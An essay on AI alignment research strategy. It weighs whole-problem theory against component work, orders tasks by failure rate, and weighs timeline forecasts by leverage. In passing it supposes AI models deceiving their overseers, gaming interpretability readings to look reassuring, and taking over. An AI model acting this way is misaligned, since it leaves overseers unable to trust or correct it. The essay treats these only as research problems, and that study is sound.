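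In a hypothetical example, eight independent problems each have a 50% chance of going well, so the chance that all of them do is about 0.4%. Completely solving one problem doubles this to about 0.8%, while raising every problem's chance from 50% to 60% brings it to about 1.7%. When there are many problems, a modest improvement on all of them can help more than a complete solution to any one.

The weak point is again the assumption that the problems are independent. A commenter on *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argued that if people can give a superintelligence adequate values, it will probably deal with the other problems itself. Someone in the same thread replied that people use "alignment" for two targets. One is a superintelligence that works out ethics and then behaves ethically, which would help with all the problems, but almost nobody is working on it. The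 other is a superintelligence that does what people want, which leaves the other problems in place while what people want is bad or confused. "Alignment" has the second meaning here, so on this view it is one necessary item among several.

Another commenter thought the list was less intractable than Dickens suggests and that most of the items were perfectly solvable, some of them mainly through governance. If each of seven problems has a 0.95 chance of being solved, the chance of solving all seven is far higher than if each has a 0.5 chance. Whether a long list of requirements is hopeless therefore depends on how many of them are really in doubt.

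### Whether people can solve the parts separately

A problem can be easy to divide even if every part has to work for the whole to succeed. A rocket needs both an engine and a guidance system, but engineers can test the engine on a stand without the guidance system. A problem is hard to divide when nobody can tell whether one part is right until the others are in place.

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt shows how much longer a problem can take when its steps can't be tested separately. Suppose a proof or an experiment has three steps, and there are ten ways to attempt each. If researchers can test each step by itself, they need at most 3 × 10 = 30 trials. If they can't tell whether a step is right until the other two are, they may need 10³ = 1,000. At one trial a week, 30 trials take seven months and 1,000 take nineteen years. If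 only two of the steps depend on each other, the total is 10² + 10 = 110. Steinhardt says the numbers are illustrative, since real approaches don't come in a fixed number of versions, but he usually finds some dependence between steps. In mathematics, the strength of the result in step one may determine how much work step two requires. In an experiment with three settings, one wrong setting may hide any sign that the other two are right.

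His remedy is to rule out whole approaches instead of trying their versions one by one. When something doesn't work, he asks why, so he can avoid everything else that would fail for the same reason. He learns little from one failed experiment, because it may have tested only a thousandth of the ways to carry out the idea. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he'd had enough data to see it within a couple of weeks. He has a strict standard for ruling something out, and feeling discouraged after a few attempts doesn't meet it. When he feels pessimistic about an idea and tries but fails to prove it can't work, he often ends up more optimistic.

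Two alignment researchers can test whether their parts are separate by writing down, before they start, what each part has to deliver to the other. If one of them can't say what "good enough" means without knowing how the other part will work, the parts interact. For example, an interpretability tool may give accurate readings of a finished model but become inaccurate once developers use those readings in training, because training then rewards the model for producing reassuring readings.

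The same difficulty affects a more ambitious way to divide alignment, which aims to turn most of it into mathematics that large numbers of outside researchers could work on in parallel. It has two parts:

- **Optimisation.** Find an efficient algorithm A that takes any precisely defined scoring function f, which gives each possible text a number between 0 and 1, and returns a text that scores at least as well as anything people could find. In symbols, E[f(A(f))] ≥ E[f(H(f))], where H(f) is the best attempt by any person or organisation (excluding those who hold cryptographic secrets) and E is an expected value.
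- **Values.** Write down what people value in purely mathematical terms. A direct list is probably hopeless, so the definition would refer to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

One would combine the algorithm and the definition of value by using the definition as the algorithm's scoring function and asking for a plan. This split is attractive because computer scientists could study the optimisation problem with their existing methods, without agreeing on anything about ethics. Another argument is that it would be safe, because people can think of the plan "do nothing", so the algorithm's plan should score at least as well as that.

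The guarantee concerns a plan's score under the mathematical definition of value, and if that definition is slightly wrong, a disastrous plan could score higher than doing nothing. The more thoroughly the algorithm searches, the more accurate the definition has to be, because a stronger search is more likely to find plans that score well because of an error. People working on values therefore can't tell when they are finished without knowing about the optimiser. The optimiser is not safe on its own either, since nothing in its specification limits what its output might do to the people who read it. The values part may also be about as hard as alignment itself, in which case the split leaves most of the problem in one piece.

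In the comments on *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, Mayer later suggests a better way to use an imperfect division. He would build a tree of tasks instead of a fixed list, splitting each large task into subtasks that are as independent as possible until someone can see how to do every task at the end of a branch. There may then be no "hardest part" left to attack, and the difficult decision at any stage is which task to split next. He admits that the splitting can take a lot of time.

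Someone who can't find a reliable division can also look for a piece that nearly every plan needs. Mayer suggests working out how to make a system robustly "want" something, though he adds that people would still have to make it want the right thing and stop it from creating misaligned subsystems. Techniques for seeing inside models are another candidate, because many different strategies use them. The risk is that a later method will solve the larger problem and cover the chosen piece as a special case. Deep learning made much of the older research on computer vision and language largely unnecessary, though that research had looked essential. If every current plan needs a piece, that is good evidence that the piece matters, but the evidence is weaker if the plans all resemble each other.

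### The order in which to take the pieces

Most people start with what they know how to do. Steinhardt used to do this too, and after finishing all the easy parts he would often find an obstacle in the hard one that made the whole plan unworkable. He then had to rethink the entire structure, which wasted most of the easy work. Starting with the hardest part avoids this, but "hard" can mean likely to fail or slow to finish. A long calculation of a familiar kind is hard mainly because it is long. If a shorter, less familiar task could also make the project unworkable, it should come first, since learning that it fails would save days of calculation.

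He gives two methods for deciding the order, both for projects in which every task has to succeed. Suppose an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher does the easy task first and it fails, she saves the 240 minutes she would have spent on the hard one, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. If she starts with the hard task, the expected saving is 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so by this measure the easy task goes first. The order would reverse if the hard task took only 2 hours or the easy task had a 95% chance of success.

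Steinhardt warns that for many tasks this method means comparing every possible order, but there is a shortcut. For two tasks with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and lengths T₁ and T₂, the comparison above puts task 1 first when (1 − p₁)T₂ is greater than (1 − p₂)T₁, which is the same as

(1 − p₁)/T₁ > (1 − p₂)/T₂.

Swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't change the expected time spent on any of the others, so sorting the whole list by (1 − p)/T gives the best order.

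That calculation assumes that a researcher learns of a failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt's other method assumes that she may discover it at any moment. Let λ, the failure rate, be the chance per minute that she finds out the task is infeasible, and suppose it stays the same however long she has been working. The probability S(t) that she is still going after t minutes then shrinks in proportion to itself:

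S′(t) = −λS(t), so S(t) = e^(−λt).

She succeeds if she gets through the full length T without discovering a failure. Her chance of success is therefore p = e^(−λT), and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(p)/T.

The rate is −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.0035 per minute, for the easy task and −ln(0.4)/240, or about 0.0038 per minute, for the hard task. The hard task now goes first, because its rate is higher and the aim is to meet failures as early as possible.

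The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how long a task runs before it fails. If failures show only at the end, the hard task always takes 240 minutes. If they can show at any time, many attempts stop early and the average time falls to about 157 minutes, which makes the hard task quicker to try first. The easy task hardly changes, falling from 30 minutes to about 28. Both methods sort tasks the same way, by their chance of failure divided by the average time they take. The expected length of the whole project is as follows.

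| When failures show | Easy task first | Hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of a task | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At a constant rate throughout | 170 minutes | 169 minutes |

Learning about failures early saves about 80 minutes, compared with between one and six for choosing the right order. In a close case like this one, a researcher should put less effort into choosing the order and more into detecting failures sooner.

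The order sometimes matters a great deal. In another of Steinhardt's examples, one task takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Doing the short task first saves 4.2 hours on average, while doing the long one first saves 0.2. The short task's failure rate is also about 25 times as high. Both methods put the short task first because it is quicker and more likely to fail. Steinhardt's impression is that sorting by failure rate makes research two to three times as efficient. He says his numbers are made up and that in practice he sorts chances of success into rough categories.

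Under this formula, an alignment project that is very likely to fail can still have a low failure rate if it takes long enough. Suppose a five-year theoretical project has a 5% chance of success. Its failure rate is −ln(0.05)/60, or about 0.05 per month. A six-month project to build a supporting tool, with a 70% chance of success, has a rate of about 0.06. If the plan needs both, the tool should come first by a small margin, even though the theory is far more likely to make the plan fail. If somebody finds a two-month check that the theory has only an even chance of passing, that check has a rate of about 0.35 per month and should come before both projects.

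Steinhardt calls such checks de-risking. The researcher looks for a quick way to become confident about whether each task is feasible, and checks as many tasks as possible before carrying any out in full. His example is a project that needs a large dataset and a model trained on it. Preparing all the data is slow, but a few thousand examples are enough for inspection by hand and some basic statistics. If the data are unsuitable, the researcher finds out before building the rest.

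Several of his other techniques suit alignment plans well:

- Put a cheating version in place of a component that is difficult to build, and see how well everything else could possibly work. A team whose plan relies on interpretability might simply tell the overseer what a test model is hiding. If the overseer still can't decide what to reward, a perfect tool wouldn't save the plan. (Cheating on the component that is the main source of doubt tells one much less.)
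- Look for a counterexample to an intermediate claim. If the plan is to prove that A implies C by way of B, a single case where A holds and B doesn't rules out that route.
- Run a simple existing method as a baseline, because complicated methods often do worse.
- Try a simplified version of the problem, or simulate the claim before trying to prove it.

A constant failure rate is the assumption least likely to hold in alignment. Tests on current models may never reveal that a method would fail on a much more capable system. In that case, the failure rate measured in the laboratory is close to zero, while the real chance of failure may be high. Changing the order of tasks doesn't fix this, so the researcher needs a different kind of check, such as an argument about what a stronger system could do.

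There are also good reasons to do an easy part early. A commenter on Mayer's post pointed out that easier versions of a problem help build the tools and intuition for the hard version. *How To Choose A Subproblem* adds that people get better at the kinds of problems they solve, so it is worth considering which skills to build. It also defends picking a question because the answer will probably be informative, even without a plan for every possible answer. These benefits are real, but they are easy to claim for almost anything, and the failure-rate calculation leaves them out.

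Asking which assumptions are safe to make helps identify the part of a problem that deserves early attention. An entrepreneur can plan as though money will turn into anything a hardware shop sells, because that is nearly true, but can't safely assume that customers will appear. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* makes this comparison and recommends usually taking the hardest part first. In an alignment plan, more computing power may be a safe assumption, like the hardware, while a reliable way to tell whether a system is deceiving its overseers may be an unsafe one, like the customers.

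### When people disagree about what the hard part is

All this assumes that researchers can name the hard part. Soares thinks it is what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training and whatever kept it aligned doesn't extend with them. He thinks most of the field is working on something else. He compares the sharp left turn to what happened with humans, whose abilities grew much faster through culture than through genes, and who invented birth control although evolution had "trained" them to reproduce.

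He went through more than a dozen research directions and asked whether each would address this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. By his count, about three approaches, all supported by MIRI, tackle part of it. One or two more might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. These are John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would find natural, and a much more ambitious form of interpretability. About two others might make small safety improvements once someone else had solved the core of the problem. At least nine either assume the problem away or hope to avoid it.

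His objection to training AI systems to be truthful shows how the test works. To keep a system truthful after the sharp left turn, people would have to know how to keep a highly capable system directed at a chosen goal. He thinks nobody can do this even for the goal of making as much diamond as possible, and diamond is far easier to define than truth. So a plan to build a truthful AI system assumes a solution to the hard part but doesn't provide one.

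His complaint about eliciting latent knowledge is different. Under that plan, a trained reporter would expose bad intentions so that developers could correct them through further training. He objects that the new abilities may come from somewhere other than training, where further training wouldn't easily reach them. The system's concepts may also change until the reporter can no longer interpret them, much as a scanner that reads an animal's visual cortex would be of little use for reading abstract thoughts about topology.

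If alignment requires solving every part of the problem and Soares is right about the missing part, excellent progress on everything else does little good, because it gets multiplied by a number close to zero. He says he predicts failure because almost nobody is trying to solve the problem, which he thinks is normally hard, not extraordinarily hard. He would be more hopeful if two hundred people were making a hundred fairly unrelated attempts, even if he expected each one to fail, and he doesn't want everyone to adopt his favourite approach.

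His tally is weak evidence by itself. He presents most of the positions he criticises as imaginary dialogues, which he didn't check with the people concerned, and he warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them. He also says it is no coincidence that he favours work connected to MIRI, which funds or offers to fund nearly everyone he sees as attacking the problem. His test is still good, and a reader who disagrees with him about what the hard part is can apply the test to a different candidate.

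One of the truthfulness researchers replied in the comments that the research had never been meant to solve the hard part. The commenter agreed that more researchers should aim at the central problems, but couldn't see those problems clearly and feared that tackling them too early would produce work that later seemed irrelevant. The commenter preferred to build up understanding of many related things and check from time to time whether the central problems had become clearer. This policy is reasonable for someone who really does go back and check, but it sets no deadline for the checking to produce a result.

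A more demanding reply is that researchers should try to overcome the hardest difficulties they can state *concretely*. A concrete difficulty doesn't need a mathematical form, but it needs examples and an account of how it makes particular approaches fail. On this view, the sharp left turn is still too vague to guide research. Researchers can instead name specific ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as running its own internal search, reasoning about how to think better, or designing new algorithms, and ask whether a given alignment method would keep up with each of them. Some of these are real problems, but they may resemble the problems that ordinary training already poses, and existing methods fail in more basic ways long before they meet anything that could be called a sharp left turn.

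Finding a concrete statement of the problem may itself be the hard part. If so, people who work only on what they can already state will make progress but miss the part that matters most. They may also fail to notice dangers that nobody has thought of. When the same vague obstacle appears in plan after plan, that seems a good reason to study it before anyone can define it. The reason is less convincing when belief in the obstacle comes from a general intuition about how intelligence develops. If years of attempts to make that intuition precise fail, nobody can tell whether the obstacle is deep or doesn't exist.

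Work on P versus NP shows one way to approach a problem that is too hard to attack directly. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of techniques can't settle it, so people who want to settle it often work on problems that look remote, such as algebraic complexity or lower bounds on circuit size. They believe these problems must be resolved before the main one or along with it. Many alignment researchers describe a similar path. They tried to write down a full solution, found they had none, and moved to questions where they could make some progress while still working on something connected to the hard part.

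The comparison with complexity theory does less to justify indirect work on alignment than it seems to. Complexity theorists have an exact statement of the problem they are approaching indirectly, and proofs that many direct approaches cannot work. Alignment researchers have neither, so it is much easier for them to believe "this will help indirectly" without good reason. Mayer's distinction between solving A to reach C and solving A to avoid C still applies. A researcher can make it testable by writing down why nobody could solve C without A, then asking someone who disagrees to find a way.

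## How to weigh the choice against the time left

Adding people speeds up some research a great deal and other research hardly at all. Many alignment researchers believe that work on the whole problem involves many steps that must be done one after another, so extra people can't speed it up, and that work on one piece involves few such steps. For them, the choice depends heavily on when powerful AI will arrive.

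### What extra people can't speed up

Soares illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose it takes 1,000 researcher-years to align an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work people can). Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each, and people can work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can hurry them. With N researchers, the work therefore takes at least

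T = max(25, 1000/N) years.

Suppose an alignment problem consists of four pieces that would each take one person 25 years and 180 pieces that would each take one person five years. Twenty people would need 50 years to finish it. Forty would need 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and the other 36 each completing five short ones. Four thousand people would also need 25 years, because the long pieces can't be divided among more people.

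Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so a field of forty or more researchers would finish with a year to spare. A research programme could do all 900 years of the parallel work immediately, but it would bring AGI forward by two years. It would remove nine tenths of the labour and less than a tenth of the time available. The field would then fail to finish before AGI, because the long pieces would still take 25 years and only 24 would remain.

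Soares was answering people who defend capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, by saying that their work helps alignment even more. In his account, one of them argues that when AGI is close, the best minds will turn to alignment, money will follow, and there will be a real misaligned mind to study. Soares doubts that the world will respond so sensibly. Even if it did, he says, this would add researcher-years, but the shortage will be of calendar years. He expects the field to have at most a handful of those once a rudimentary AGI exists. If the field has to rebuild its basic concepts three times before it can see the problem clearly, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

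His clearest example of parallel work is the study of one AI mind, because many researchers could each take a part if they had good enough tools for looking inside it. For serial work, it is theory, especially the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. He puts much current alignment work somewhere in between. As a rule of thumb, the closer the work is to observing how today's systems behave, the more people can usefully do it at once.

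Under Soares's model, if the long pieces take 25 years and AGI is ten years away, starting them today is useless. Serial depth is a reason to begin early only if the work has a fair chance of finishing in time. A researcher who takes the 25 years literally and expects AGI in the 2030s should try to delay AGI, find a plan that doesn't need the long pieces, or find a way to shorten them. Soares's actual view is less rigid than his model. He would like many more people to try theoretical work on agents, but he is too pessimistic about it to want everyone doing it.

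The choice also depends on whether somebody has already started on the piece. If nobody has, each year of delay pushes the completion of a long piece back by a year. Once someone is working on it, a newcomer speeds it up much less, though a second independent attempt is useful if the first is likely to fail.

### Work that is worth more early, and work that is worth more late

Serial depth is one of five effects that the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), thought could greatly change the value of an hour's work. Only one of the five, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making a certain kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation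 was the better route. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

The other four favour an early start. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early. Labour can also produce more labour, so an hour spent building a movement might yield a hundred hours later. The last effect is serial depth, which Ord explains with a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He was least sure about this effect. He thought it gave some reason not to save all the research for the last possible year, but he couldn't say how far ahead it had to begin. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most, far less than 25.

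When he wrote, the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most prominent AI researchers was 2050. Since that left 25 to 35 years, he recommended devoting the next decade largely to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later. That decade is over, so anyone who accepts both his reasoning and the shorter forecasts people make now should already have moved most of their effort to direct work.

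Nearsightedness is a problem for both kinds of work. A tool built for one family of models may be obsolete by the time it is needed, and a general theory may address a problem that dangerous systems turn out not to have. Under Ord's scheme, the one argument for whole-problem work is that a sketch of the whole problem helps other researchers see which components to work on. That makes the sketch a form of course setting, which is most valuable early. This is a good argument for spending some months on a sketch, but a much weaker one for spending fifteen years on theory.

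### Is foundational work really the serial kind?

Soares supports his view with the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks progress often came only with a new generation. He also thinks advances like general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry are hard to make unless somebody withdraws for several years to rework the concepts.

These discoveries may have taken much longer than they had to, because few people were working on them and nobody faced a deadline. Nobody knows how fast the same physics would have gone with two thousand well-paid people and a deadline. These discoveries are also famous partly because one person made each of them, so a list of famous discoveries will understate how often large groups make discoveries.

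John Wentworth's research is a more direct test, since it is current foundational alignment work. He studies natural abstractions, the high-level concepts that very different minds would all settle on because of how the world is structured. For example, the energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas in a box soon contain everything useful for predicting its behavior, no matter who is predicting. At the end of 2024, he estimated that working with one collaborator had roughly tripled his productivity, and that they needed about that much improvement again to be on track. If the work were purely serial, a second person could not have tripled its speed. But this is one researcher's estimate of his own output, and the gains might stop well before a team reaches fifty people.

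Wentworth's account of the remaining work gives reasons both for and against dividing it up. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he describes two routes to understanding abstraction. One is to look for properties of physical systems that make certain concepts fit them, and the other is to look for laws about how trained networks come to represent patterns in the world. The routes have different bottlenecks, so two groups could work on them at the same time, and progress on either would make the other much easier. But on both he is still looking for what he calls the next foothold, and he doesn't know what it will look like, so a manager can't yet assign fifty people to build on it.

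Some of his readers doubt that the work is structured this way. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought that he was generalising too quickly from a few examples, and that he should study many particular concepts closely first. Another guessed that some 10,000 people in history had each contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts as he had, and that most of the work was still to do. This commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. If that is right, foundational work consists of a great many modest contributions rather than four long chains. It would suit a large field much better than Soares supposes, but there would also be far more work to do.

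Practical work can have serial depth too. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives some kinds of international agreement as a possible example. Likewise, a team that wants to test a monitoring method on each new generation of models has to wait for each generation. So "foundational" is only a rough sign that a project is serial. It is better to list the steps that really have to wait for one another, estimate how long each would take a well-staffed team, and add them up. A researcher who can't name any steps may still be doing good work, but has no grounds for saying that it must take 20 years, or that it could be done in five. (AI systems that do research could shorten some of these chains, which is part of the case for planning a handover.)

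### Whether short timelines favour component work

The common view is that short timelines favor working on one piece of the problem. A better way to monitor today's models might be in use within a year or two, while half a theory of agency may be of no use. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes this approach in *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025. He assumes that most alignment techniques will see no major breakthroughs, so his plan relies on roughly the tools that exist now and concentrates on preventing the worst outcomes.

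Wentworth disagreed in *The Plan*, his 2021 statement of research priorities. His median estimate for AGI was then 10 to 15 years away, but he said that timelines hardly affected what he should do. They would have to fall to about 18 to 24 months before he changed strategy much. He expected to need less than 12 months to turn whatever he understood by then into something usable, and he added a margin because plans overrun.

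He argued that people were so confused about agents and their goals that nearly all the available gains would come from reducing the confusion, and that partial understanding would be useful too. He didn't claim that he could solve alignment in two years. Builders needed better materials and a better grasp of structures to get from castles to skyscrapers, but if their deadline had suddenly moved closer, they could still have put up the best building their knowledge allowed. Similarly, he expected his work on abstraction to produce good interpretability tools long before the full theory was ready. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months making his algorithms efficient and then applied them to interpretability.

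The disagreement is therefore more about whether partial understanding is useful than about how much time is left. In Soares's toy model, completing three and a half of the four long pieces is no use. If each advance in understanding is useful on its own, as Wentworth expects, a theorist can keep working until late and still have something to offer, but if understanding is useful only when complete, the theorist needs to be confident of finishing.

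Around the start of 2024, Wentworth and his collaborator spent three to four months on an image editor based on their theory, taking the easiest and crudest option at every turn. It didn't work very well. They had hoped to learn something useful even from a failure, but they learned little and came to regard the project as a major mistake. An earlier experiment on a much smaller network had gone about as well, but he had been pleased with it because he was asking less of it. This suggests that turning theory into tools is harder than the 12-month figure implies, though it doesn't show that 18 months of serious engineering would fail. Anyone who plans to switch late would do well to try turning a small piece of theory into a tool early.

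Wentworth has since changed his timelines and his odds, but not his approach. By the end of 2024 he thought AI might be two or three years from improving itself without help if the new reasoning models were as important as enthusiasts believed, and perhaps ten years away otherwise. His estimate of the chance of a good outcome had fallen from better than even in 2021 to below 50%, because he had largely stopped hoping that the field would soon agree on a framework and speed up. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he commits to foundational work "until very late in the game", without repeating the figure of 18 to 24 months, and gives a somewhat different reason for it. If time is short, people will have to pass some of the research to AI systems, and he expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even then, because somebody has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

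A rule like "switch two years before AGI" leaves a practical difficulty, which is that nobody knows when two years before AGI is.

### The spread of current forecasts

Forecasters disagree about which event they are forecasting as well as when it will happen. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) collects several forecasts and adds his own. Daniel Kokotajlo is at the short end. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, regularly revises its numbers, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts also lean short. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is at the long end.

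| Forecaster | As of | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | First half of 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028, 50% by 2030 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 50% by 2038 |
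| Erdil | Cited in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 50% by 2045 |

Scott Alexander's forecast falls between the extremes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. Companies could automate AI research well before AI transforms anything else, so Greenblatt's milestone should come earlier than Erdil's even if they agreed about everything. The date that matters for this choice is the one by which an alignment method has to work. Ord picked his milestone with planning in mind, and in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin he kept the 2038 median and called the milestone the deadline for alignment.

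The medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from three years to a hundred. A policymaker who heard Kokotajlo's forecast as "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five, but Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that AI will arrive within a year and another 10% that it will take more than 25.

Forecasts can also change a lot in a few years. The average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, went from about 50 years away to about five over five years. Since 2023, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later, while Erdil has moved his earlier. A researcher who changed projects each time a respected forecaster changed their median estimate would finish very little.

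By these numbers, Wentworth's threshold is closer than it looked in 2021. In October 2026, September 2028 is 23 months away, so on Greenblatt's forecast the chance that the time to switch has already come is about one in four, at least if full automation of AI research is the event that matters. A theorist who would switch at 24 months needs to decide how large that chance has to be before acting on it. A theorist who waited for certainty would switch too late in most of the cases where switching was right.

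### Acting on the whole distribution

Planning for the median date ignores most of what the forecasts contain. It is better to divide the future into periods and ask two questions about each: how likely transformative AI is to arrive then, and how much a given effort would improve the outcome if it did. The second quantity is leverage. If a result becomes usable at date r and is worth v whenever it is available in time, its expected value is

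V = v × Σ p(t)L(t), summed over the periods from r onwards,

where p(t) is the probability of arrival in period t and L(t) is the leverage in that period. A slow project loses all the periods before r, so it needs a larger v to make up for them.

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) compares leverage in worlds where full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each one is. The usual case for concentrating on 2027 is that few people are working on the problem now and the risk of an AI takeover is higher when everything happens fast. MacAskill and Taylor add that safety researchers are now unusually close to the leading companies and will probably have less influence later, especially if governments or Chinese developers take the lead.

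On the other side, the community working on the problem has grown by 10 to 25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by between two and six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. People would also understand the problem better by then, and they would probably have a longer period in which controlled AI systems could help with the research. But governments and other institutions would have had time to take up the problem, which leaves less for any one person to add.

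MacAskill and Taylor think people have neglected another factor, how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the world is likely to end up under a tiny group of dictators anyway. Each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of reflection, then multiplied those chances together.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
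|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill disagree greatly about how much preventing a takeover is worth, but both value it most in the 2035 world. By Taylor's numbers, it is worth 29% more there than in the 2027 world, and by MacAskill's, 54% more. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore aim at 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The authors find it plausible that experienced people who can start direct work immediately meet this condition. They think funders should aim closer to 2035, because spending large sums well takes time.

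MacAskill and Taylor say their estimates could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day, and they care more about the method than the figures. They conclude that work against AI takeover, which includes alignment, probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. That counts against theory that can't be of use before the 2040s, but not against a whole-problem project that could deliver by 2033 or produce useful results along the way. It also gives an experienced interpretability researcher a reason to aim at the next few years that a first-year student with the same interests doesn't have.

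### How large the penalty on slow work is

In his June 2026 essay *Timelines to what?*, Levin proposes a weighting more favourable to fast work. He thinks people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, because these are spread over the years before and after any technical milestone. Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution of how important decisions will be over time, which is noticeably later than his capability forecasts. Levin multiplies this distribution by leverage, which he sets at three times the normal level before 2029 and a third of the normal level after 2036, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

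| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

His example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes its holder 40% more effective each year. It beats going straight into a job if one looks at decision importance alone, and loses once leverage comes in. He thinks research aimed at long timelines does even worse than the degree. It loses leverage because more people will be working on the problem by then, and it also has to guess what AI development will look like. (Wentworth could reply that he wants a theory of agents in general precisely so that it doesn't depend on such a guess.)

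The same figures show how much better a slow project has to be. The table below gives the share of the total weight that remains when a result becomes usable, using Kokotajlo's raw probabilities, Greenblatt's decision importance and Levin's final weights.

| Usable from the start of | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 72% | 85% | 56% |
| 2033 | 37% | 60% | 32% |
| 2037 | 24% | 40% | 13% |

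On Levin's weights, a theory that can't be used until 2037 has to be about eight times as valuable as something usable today to match it. On Greenblatt's figures, it has to be only two and a half times as valuable. The difference comes entirely from the leverage multipliers, which Levin took from an internal survey about a slightly different question and describes as quite possibly totally wrong. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to believe the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 before using the 44% and 13%.

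The result changes a good deal if the theory becomes usable in stages. Suppose half of its value is usable at the start of 2029 and the rest only in 2037. On Levin's figures, the theory then keeps about 35% of the weight instead of 13%, so it has to be about three times as valuable as the quick project instead of eight times.

Even a factor of eight doesn't settle the choice, because the two projects may differ in value. Someone who thinks alignment is conjunctive, and that a quick component would contribute almost nothing without the rest, may believe the theory is a hundred times as valuable and still choose it. Someone who thinks the problem is layered may see little difference in value, and then a factor of two is enough to rule out the slow project.

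Ord argues for slow work using a broader distribution of AI timelines. He estimates that another book would take about five years to have any effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had previously thought he had no time left to write one. He also lists foundational research, founding a field and completing a PhD as work that takes a long time to pay off. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best about half the time once they account for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

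Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late, so he does not claim that slow work is better in general. The 80% also leaves out leverage, the main source of Levin's penalty. Ord objects to moving from hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI to betting on it. He thinks governments and academia do too little to prepare for it coming soon, while people who already work on AI risk probably undervalue anything that takes five years or more.

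His argument also applies to component work. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies and the core techniques may be different from today's. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. He therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on present details. Someone who builds a tool that works only on one current architecture is betting that transformative AI will come early, even if they have never thought about timelines. A possible compromise is Wentworth's policy in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) of working on the bottlenecks that many different plans share, which gives his results more ways to be useful.

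### Switching later, and where success is possible

One argument for starting with short timelines is that switching from a fast plan to a slow one is easier than the reverse, since there will be time to reconsider if AI turns out to be far off. Delaney includes this among his reasons to act on shorter timelines, but he notes an exception for plans whose steps must be done in sequence and can't be rushed at the end. That exception covers the work that the whole-problem side wants to protect. If a theory really needs fifteen years, a researcher who first spends five years on quick projects will finish it five years later, even if AI turns out to be far off. The argument is therefore strong for people whose slow alternative has few sequential steps. For the field as a whole, the argument and its exception together suggest keeping at least a few people on each long sequence of work while most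 of the others work on things they can finish soon.

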